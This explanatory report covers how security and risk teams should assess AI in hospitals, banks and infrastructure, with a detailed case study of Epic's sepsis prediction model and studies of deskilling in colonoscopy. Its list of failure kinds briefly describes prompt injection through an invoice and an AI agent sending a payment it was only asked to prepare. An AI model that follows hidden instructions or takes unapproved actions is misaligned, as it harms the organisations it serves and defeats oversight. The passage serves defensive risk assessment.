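# What security and risk teams need to assess differently when AI runs in critical infrastructure, healthcare and finance

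## What a conventional security review covers and what AI adds

Hospitals, banks and the operators of power, water and transport networks use artificial intelligence in processes whose failure can injure people, cut off a service or lose money. An embedded AI system is a machine-learning or language-model component of a clinical, industrial or financial process, such as a model that scores ward patients for their risk of getting worse or a program that drafts replies to a bank's customers. Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model is a machine-learning system that has learned from a very large body of text and produces text in response to a request.

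*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of US hospitals used AI of some kind in 2025, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to a national survey. The share using generative AI, which produces new text, rose from 32% to 77% in a year. The most common use was software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The hospitals reported their own use, and only 55% of those in scope replied, though the researchers weighted the answers to correct for that.

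In 2026, 196 firms answered a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British financial firms. Of these, 86% used AI, according to *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a summary of the results by the legal publisher Legal 500. The figure for 2024 was 75%, but the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, so the size of the rise is uncertain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) gives a similar figure, 81%, for the firms in its own survey.

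For infrastructure the picture is less exact. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight other government agencies, contains no adoption percentage. It does describe where the AI sits. Predictive models typically work close to the equipment and in the systems that supervise a site, while language models typically work in the business offices, sometimes on data from the plant. (Operational technology is the trade's name for computers that monitor or control physical equipment.)

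Responsibility for an embedded AI system is often split between the provider, which makes the system available, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work. A company that sells a hospital an electronic records system with a risk model inside is a provider, and the hospital is the deployer. One organisation can be both. Among hospitals that used AI, 51% reported developing some of it themselves, which Richwine and colleagues think mostly means they had adapted a commercial model. The split matters for any assessment because the provider knows how it built the model, while the deployer knows the patients, pumps or payments the model is used on.

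### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to people, property or essential services, whatever the cause. Security is the protection of the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, mainly against deliberate acts. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it is there when people need it. CISA makes the same distinction but limits "safety" to physical safety around industrial equipment. Hospitals and banks need the wider definition because it also covers harms such as a payment that never arrives.

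Suppose a water company's pump controller keeps the pressure in a main at 8 bar. Last year the company replaced a stretch of the main with cheaper pipe that can withstand only 6 bar, and nobody changed the setting. The controller is going to burst the pipe, even though it does well on all three security properties. No one has attacked it, its software is genuine, its passwords are strong, its commands arrive unaltered and it has not missed an hour of service.

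A security breach can also leave safety unaffected, as when a thief copies the water company's billing records. Other breaches do compromise safety. An intruder who raised the pressure setting from 6 bar to 8 would cause the same burst. The cause matters to the company because a better password would prevent only the intruder's version. A relief valve that opens at 6 bar would protect against both.

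### The steps of a conventional review

A conventional security review begins with assets, the things worth protecting. At the pumping station these are the controller, its settings, the laptop an engineer can use to change them, and the water supply. The reviewers then list threats, meaning whoever or whatever could harm the assets, such as an extortion gang or a contractor with a grudge. Good reviewers also include accidents and floods, though they spend most of their effort on people with bad intentions. Next they list vulnerabilities, the weaknesses a threat could exploit, such as a remote-access account that still has its factory password.

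Controls are the measures the company takes against these dangers. It might put the controller on a separate network, log every change of setting and keep a spare unit. Residual risk is the danger that remains once the controls are in place. Reviewers rate it by how likely an event is and how bad it would be, the two quantities CISA combines in its definition of risk. An authorized manager then either accepts the residual risk or pays for more controls.

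Reviewers who follow these steps assume, though they rarely say so, that a system that behaves as built is behaving correctly. They check that the software in use is the version the company approved, and that only authorised people have accessed or changed it. They leave it to the engineers who designed and tested the software to judge whether the approved version does the right thing.

This division of labour is reasonable for ordinary software, because people wrote its rules and reviewers can read them. Testers can try values just above and just below a limit and get the same results each time. The burst pipe shows that the assumption can still fail, but in a way that people can find. A colleague comparing the controller's settings with the pipe's data sheet would have spotted the mismatch in minutes.

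### What changes when software learns its behaviour

Suppose the company replaces the fixed setting with a model that has learned from three years of the station's readings how hard to run the pump. The model's behaviour comes from a large set of numbers that training adjusted until its outputs fitted the data, so it has no "8 bar" line for reviewers to check. Reviewers should still confirm that the file is the one the provider delivered, because that catches tampering. The check doesn't show what the model will do on a night colder than any in those three years. CISA also warns that people may struggle to understand how a model reached a decision, which makes an error hard to diagnose even once someone notices it.

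A learned model's errors are also statistical. It will be wrong in some share of cases even when it works as built, and a small error rate can still produce many false alarms. Suppose an operator has 1,000 pumps, 10 of which will fail this month. A model catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy ones, so the maintenance crew receives 9 true warnings and about 50 false ones. The operator has no bug to patch. It can raise the alarm threshold, but the model will then miss more real failures, and the right balance depends on how serious a missed failure would be. CISA tells operators to compare false alarms with the rate of true ones, and cautions that false alarms distract staff and can lead them to make mistakes.

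Language models can also give different outputs for the same input. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually picks among them with some deliberate randomness. A single passed test therefore checks only one of many possible answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 tries on average, and the tries are independent, a tester who repeats the question 20 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.995^20 ≈ 0.90). The tester would need about 600 runs of that one question to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. Engineers can reduce the randomness, which makes the answers more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate. Many predictive models have no such randomness and give the same score for the same patient every time, but that score may still be wrong.

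AI systems still need a conventional security review. CISA points out that access control, auditing and encryption protect them as they protect any other system, and the US standards institute NIST is trying to fit AI into its existing cybersecurity framework. NIST's preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers three areas of cybersecurity work: securing the components of AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST covers the wider risks of AI in a separate framework. If an organisation commissions only a security review, nobody may check whether the model's outputs are correct.

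### Five kinds of failure

The failures that an assessment of embedded AI has to cover fall into five kinds.

1. Error without an attacker: the system gives a wrong output while running exactly as its provider built it, as when a model reports that a healthy turbine is failing and the operator shuts it down.
2. Drift: the system loses accuracy after deployment because the data or the process no longer match those the model learned from, as when a factory changes its raw material and the model goes on judging quality by the old one.
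3. Manipulation through inputs or data: someone shapes what the model reads or learns from in order to control its output, as when a fraudster hides an instruction in an invoice and the language model that processes the invoice follows it (a technique called prompt injection).
4. Unauthorised action by an agent: an AI agent, which is a system built on a language model that takes actions through tools and accounts as well as producing text, does something that nobody with authority approved, as when a clerk asks it to prepare a payment and it sends the money.
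5. Loss or change of the supplier's model: the provider withdraws or alters a model on which the deployer's process depends, as when an overnight update changes how a bank's software sorts complaints.

A conventional review will catch some of this. Manipulation is the most familiar problem to a security team because there is an attacker to look for. But the attacker may not need to break in, because the invoice arrives by the normal route and the model is supposed to read it.

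Error and drift are much easier to miss. They can happen without an attacker and leave no trace in an access log, so a team that watches only for intrusion won't notice them. Drift also sets in after the review is over, so monitoring after deployment matters more for catching it than checks beforehand. Yet Legal 500 reports that in the British survey, checks on data risks before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards.

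With agents, the problem is permissions. A reviewer can confirm that an agent's account is allowed to make payments, and the log will later show a permitted payment, but neither check establishes whether anyone wanted that payment. So far, few firms seem to use agents in the riskiest way. Of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

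Security teams plan for a supplier's outage because it is a loss of availability, but a model that changes while staying online is harder to notice. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among members of this advisory group about how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. Outside suppliers accounted for 39% of the AI systems in the British survey and 53% of those that firms considered highly material. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's reading of the same results, adds that three companies held 54% of the reported relationships with model providers and that only a minority of firms had tested their exit plans.

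One incident can involve more than one kind of problem. If the hidden text in the invoice causes an agent to send money, the bank has suffered both a manipulation and an unauthorised action. Both are worth recording because they have different fixes. The bank can screen what the agent reads and cap what it may pay without a person's approval. The cap would also help if the agent made the same payment by mistake.

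### The assurance traditions already in place

Each sector has its own discipline for dealing with systems that can cause harm without an attacker, often in a different department from the security team. In industrial plants, this discipline is functional safety. Its engineers identify the hazards, decide how reliable each protective function must be, and then have to demonstrate that it is that reliable. The relief valve on the water main is an example of this approach. Learned models are hard to fit into this process, and CISA cautions that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

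Hospitals can draw on medical-device risk management, in which the manufacturer works out how a device could hurt a patient, estimates how likely and severe each harm would be, reduces the risks and keeps collecting reports once the device is in use.

Banks have model risk management, a process for listing, validating, monitoring and challenging the models they rely on. It is the tradition closest to the problem of assessing AI because it assumes that a model can be wrong, but some practitioners doubt that it can cope in its present form. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three roundtables it held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants called the British supervisory statement on model risk pragmatic, but several also said that their traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. Validators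 have traditionally tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but with more complex models they can no longer do this fully, or at all. Some participants wanted to shift the effort towards testing and monitoring the whole system and limiting what it may do. The roundtables were off the record and the summary gives no count of who held which view, so it is hard to tell how many firms would agree.

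## A sepsis warning model that performed worse in use than its developer reported

A hospital model that predicts sepsis is a well-documented case of an AI system that went wrong without an attacker. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids help, but doctors often cannot be sure a patient has sepsis until some time after it has begun.

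Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a formula that weighs facts already in the patient's record, including any antibiotics, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. Epic developed the formula on patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* gives the number of encounters as about 405,000.

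By 2021 the model had 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals between them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. It was easy to adopt because it came inside a records system that 56% of US hospitals and health systems already used. Loose federal regulation also helped it spread, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gave hospitals another reason to want the model. Yet University of Michigan researchers, who published a test of the model in 2021, wrote that nobody had adequately checked how well it found patients with sepsis, despite its wide use.

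### The Michigan validation

To validate a model, researchers compare its predictions with what later happened to the patients. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports this comparison for 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of the stays.

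At Michigan, the model's area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. This measure is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A result of 0.63 means that the model ranked about 63 in 100 such pairs correctly, not that 63% of its alerts were right.

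Because the area covers every possible threshold at once, it can't tell a ward what to expect from the threshold in use. Michigan Medicine alerted staff at a score of 6. At that setting the study gave these results:

- Sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, was 33%.
- Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone, was 83%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 12%.

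Calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, is separate from ranking. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will develop sepsis. Doubling all the model's predicted risks would keep the patients in the same order but make the calibration poor. Wong and colleagues judged the Epic model poor at both ranking and calibration.

The share of correct alerts is low because few patients have sepsis and the model makes many errors. In 1,000 admissions, 70 (7%) involve sepsis. With 33% sensitivity, the model catches 23 of them and misses 47. It also wrongly flags 17% of the other 930, which makes 158 false alarms. Staff therefore get 181 alerts, of which 23, or just under 13%, are correct. The unrounded counts (843 of 6,971) give the study's 12%.

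As with the warnings about failing pumps, false alarms outnumber true ones mainly because the predicted event is uncommon (the base-rate effect). Even if the model had caught all 70 cases, only 31% of its alerts would have been right if it still flagged 17% of everyone else. The base rate also makes the figure for patients without an alert look more impressive. At Michigan, 95% of them were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

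Staff would have learned nothing new from some of the 23 correct alerts. Wong and colleagues found 183 patients with sepsis, or about 5 in every 1,000 stays, whom the model flagged and who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert could have helped these patients most, but staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one of them. Healthcare Innovation reports that 60% of the patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway.

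### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that his team and Epic differed over what counted as sepsis and when it began. Epic had not miscalculated, but it had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It had also dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis, and when.

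A hospital study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes gives this explanation some support, since it arrived at 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The study also reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after the hospital introduced the alerts. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) consider that result open to serious bias. Staff who are paying more attention to sepsis may record more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient did better.

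Timing seems to have mattered at least as much as the definition. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the same model three ways on 77,582 Michigan hospital stays.

| Scores that counted | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
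| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians began to test or treat | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers call this label leakage, which means that information about the answer gets into the prediction. An antibiotic order can raise the score, but the doctor who wrote it already suspects an infection. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The result of 0.47 is slightly worse than chance, and it covers the period when a warning would have been most useful.

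That last figure may slightly understate the model's performance. A patient's record holds less information early in the stay, which would make any model less accurate, and a doctor can order a blood test without suspecting sepsis. But alerts came late at other hospitals too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments.

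The model's performance also depends on the hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison covering more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other conditions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the area under the curve ranged from 0.54 at one of the nine hospitals to 0.72 at the best two.

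### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic told Fierce Healthcare in 2021 that the Michigan analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic said the analysis used a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, and recommended a higher one for ward doctors and nurses. It also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the formula and its inputs.

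A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed more than the 67% of sepsis patients it already missed. It also could not have improved the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Kamran and colleagues point out that Michigan's setting of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Even a hospital that can read the model's formula has to test the model on its own patients to learn how accurate it is there.

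In 2022 Epic released a second version. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, the company said it wanted to improve accuracy and make the alerts more meaningful to clinicians. The new model combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records, which Epic calls localisation. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems that had each localised it. The study compared the systems at the score threshold that caught 60% of cases in each.

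| Health system | Area under the curve | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value at that score | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's area under the curve ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alerts were correct. The right alert threshold varied so much between hospitals that one hospital's setting could work badly at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

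The last column of the table depends on how patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour are counted. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria then without one. If those patients count as missed, Michigan's threshold catches about 42% (0.6 × 0.7) of all its sepsis cases instead of 60%. A model could have given little warning for patients who were already that ill on arrival, but a hospital still needs another way to find them.

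Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and found much less label leakage. Accuracy held up when they counted only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, though under one definition of sepsis it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for scores before the first lactate test. The model's accuracy on the same patients was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used. When two parties quote different figures for one model, it is worth first checking whether they defined sepsis the same way.

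### Alert fatigue

Staff who receive many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the four health systems, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours. The positive predictive values in the table are higher because they count each patient only once and include sepsis that develops at any time during the stay.

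In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters. They ran the second version without localisation on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston. When they judged the model by each patient's highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. The area fell to 0.62 when they judged the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them, and 4% of alerts were correct, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

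A hospital can reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones about a patient for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing, though they warn that it doesn't make the alerts more accurate. In a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, it cut the area under the curve to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later warning that would have been correct. The drop might be smaller with a localised model, but a hospital should test its silencing rule along with the model.

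Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that having 60% of alerts correct might be a reasonable balance between fatigue and benefit. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold brought the second version above 50%. But these studies inferred fatigue from the number of alerts and did not observe how nurses and doctors responded to them.

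### Other Epic tools

Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients. None of the five tools for which they could pool results had an average area under the curve above 0.79, and the sepsis model averaged 0.65. For sepsis, readmission and end-of-life care, the range Epic reported was entirely above the pooled range. Epic's index of general deterioration averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported. Results varied so much between sites that these averages can't reliably predict how well a tool will perform at a particular hospital.

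Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of these studies concerned its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model can be localised. The first point is fair for sepsis, where all three pooled studies tested the original version. But in August 2025 Epic said that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

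### What uptime and intrusion monitoring would have shown

Michigan's IT staff could have monitored the original model around the clock without seeing anything wrong. Uptime monitors check that the service is running and that new scores keep arriving, while intrusion monitors check for strange logins, altered files and unusual traffic. The model produced scores throughout the study, and the researchers attributed none of its errors to an outage or an intruder. Its formula had fixed weights, so a check for tampering would have found no changes during the study.

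Neither monitor would have picked up the 1,709 patients with sepsis whom the model missed. In a log, a low score for a patient who is developing sepsis looks the same as a low score for one who isn't. The hospital can tell them apart only by comparing the scores with which patients developed sepsis.

### A monitoring plan

The comparison should begin before any nurse sees an alert. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently first, so that it produces scores but nobody acts on them. Mass General Brigham did this from March to August 2024, after training the second version on about 250,000 of its own earlier encounters. Dutta and colleagues checked accuracy week by week, and separately by sex, race, ethnicity and type of hospital, and found no drift over those months. A silent run also gives the hospital the baseline it needs to tell later whether a poor model has got worse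 or never suited its patients.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients a month and its silent run gives results like Oregon's, with 6.4% of patients developing sepsis, 60% sensitivity and 88% specificity. In an average month, the model correctly flags 38 patients with sepsis, misses 26 and raises 112 false alarms. It therefore flags 150 patients a month, or about 35 a week, and a quarter of the alerts are correct.

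These figures will vary by chance even if the model's performance doesn't change. In a single month the positive predictive value could easily be anywhere from 18% to 32%, so one month at 20% is weak evidence of a decline. Over three months the range narrows to between 21% and 29%, and the range for sensitivity is 53% to 67%. The signs of drift in the table below are based on these ranges. None of the studies gives a threshold for switching a model off, so the triggers in the last column are only examples of limits that clinicians might agree on before launch.

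| What the hospital checks | Sign of drift | Wait for outcome labels | Trigger for suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local validation, before launch and after each new version | Results clearly below the provider's figures or the last silent run | Length of the run plus about three weeks | Alerts stay off unless the model finds patients whom clinicians would have missed |
| Alert volume | Fewer than 23 or more than 46 patients flagged in a week | None | Twice the usual number for two weeks with no known cause |
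| Positive predictive value | Below 21% over three months | Two days for sepsis in the next 12 hours, about three weeks for the whole stay | Below 15% over three months |
| Missed cases | Sensitivity below 53% over three months | About three weeks, plus time to review records | Sensitivity below 45%, or several serious misses with a common cause |
| Input changes | A jump in blank entries or in the average value of an input | None | Loss of an important input, with suspension the same day |
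| Subgroup results | One group's sensitivity falls while the others hold steady | Up to a year for small groups | Sensitivity for a group falls by a third, after which staff screen that group by hand |

How long a hospital must wait to check an alert depends on the definition of sepsis and the length of hospital stays. The definition that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 allows organ failure to appear up to 24 hours after a suspected infection. A hospital can therefore check whether a patient developed sepsis within 12 hours of an alert roughly two days after the alert. To know whether the patient developed sepsis at any point during the stay, it has to wait for discharge. In the health system with the longest stays of the four, a quarter of sepsis patients stayed about 21 days or longer.

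Teams can monitor alert volume and inputs without outcome labels, so these give the earliest warning. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked alert numbers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. A weekly count could pick up that kind of sudden change in patients. Input failures can be harder to spot. At Mass General Brigham, the model treats a blank oxygen entry as a patient breathing ordinary air. If a software change cut off that data, patients on oxygen would look healthier than they are, and nothing about the blank entries would trigger an error.

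Positive predictive value can fall even when the model hasn't changed. If sepsis in the example hospital dropped from 6.4% to 4% of patients, the share of correct alerts would fall from 25% to 17% with the same sensitivity and specificity. The hospital should therefore plot its sepsis rate next to the alert figures. An alert can also affect whether it is later counted as correct. A doctor who sees one may order cultures and antibiotics, and the hospital later uses those orders to help decide whether the patient had sepsis. Wong and colleagues know of no standard solution, but they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model went live, which is some reassurance.

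Sepsis cases that clinicians miss may instead make the measured sensitivity too high, because a patient whom nobody tests or treats for infection is never counted as having sepsis. Reviewing the records of a sample of patients who unexpectedly died or went to intensive care would find some of these cases.

The evidence on subgroups is mixed. In the four health systems, accuracy varied with each group's sepsis rate, and the researchers saw no major departure from that pattern by age, sex, race or ethnicity. At Tufts, the model wrongly flagged about 32% of patients over 69 who didn't have sepsis, compared with 12% of all patients without sepsis. Small groups take longer to assess because they have fewer sepsis cases. A group that makes up a tenth of the example hospital's patients would have only about 77 cases a year, so a year of data would leave the model's sensitivity for that group uncertain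 by 11 percentage points either way.

Suspending the model is safe only if something replaces it. The four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care, so they couldn't test the old and new models silently side by side. A hospital could go back to having nurses screen patients with a simple checklist, if staff have kept up the skill. But Wong and colleagues rate the second version above the simple scores such checklists use, so switching it off could also mean missing patients with sepsis. If a recent update or threshold change caused the fault, returning to the previous version or threshold may be safer than suspension, provided the contract with the supplier allows it.

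## Colonoscopy with and without AI: whether people can still act as the fallback

A hospital that suspends its sepsis model depends on nurses who can still screen patients by hand. Many risk assessments likewise count "a human reviews the output" and "revert to manual" as controls. Human review works only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong. Reverting to manual requires staff who can still do the job without the AI, and enough of them to keep up. Researchers have tested parts of both assumptions on doctors, mostly in small studies.

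### What AI adds to a colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. The AI analyses the video as the endoscopist works and marks anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. A higher rate is associated with better protection against bowel cancer.

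Randomised trials generally show that AI helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 685-patient trial in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The gain was mostly in small adenomas, and nobody yet knows whether finding more of them saves lives. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that endoscopists using AI remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which costs money and worries patients without preventing cancer.

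The evidence from breast screening is stronger. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%, according to Sánchez. A hospital that rejected such tools to protect its doctors' skills would give up benefits like these.

### The Polish study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how endoscopists performed without AI after they had begun using it. The 19 endoscopists worked at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

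The centres introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial, and from then on used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

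The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the lower rate reflects missed adenomas, endoscopists missed them in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients. The number of advanced adenomas found, the kind most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 6 per 100 examinations, but that is too few to rule out a change.

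The endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, compared with 22.4% without it over the same months. The rate with AI was no better than their own rate before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group were already doing worse than usual without it.

### Other explanations for the fall

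The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who worked through the same months without ever using AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also have lowered the detection rate. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took.

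The patients also differed. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a drop of about the same size. But an adjustment can only account for recorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

The detection rate also fell furthest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates. At one of them, it fell 12 percentage points from 39.7%. A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, whatever equipment it uses. This effect is called regression to the mean, and the researchers accept that it could explain the large falls at those centres.

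Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) also questioned what the fall meant. In a letter with the same title as the study, they argue that endoscopists may have shifted their effort. If the AI reliably points out polyps, a doctor might spend less time scanning each image and more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They consider this shift harmful only if the hospital lets doctors lose the skills they need to work without AI. The argument is reasonable, but the fall is just as much of a problem for a hospital whose AI is down. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as a way of generating hypotheses and called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

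### A Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to such a trial so far. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

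| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced group. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The less experienced group's rate stayed above its starting level, but this seems to be because the three endoscopists with the lowest starting rates did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase. The rise almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between endoscopists.

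The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so they don't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either, because every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order.

The studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital giving up AI permanently, but it would be less help in a sudden outage, because on the first day the doctors would be in much the same position as the Polish endoscopists on a day without it.

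### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. It occurs while the AI is on and can affect people whose own skills are intact. Deskilling is a decline in ability from doing a task less often, and it becomes visible when the AI is off. A radiologist who sees a tumour but dismisses it because the AI rated the scan clear shows automation bias. If she can no longer recognise the tumour because she has relied on the AI for years, she has been deskilled.

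The Polish result may reflect reduced attention more than lost skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. The remedy depends on the cause, because practice restores a skill but may do little for a doctor who has stopped looking carefully.

The clearest evidence of automation bias comes from a randomised experiment in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put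 errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of the doctors used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

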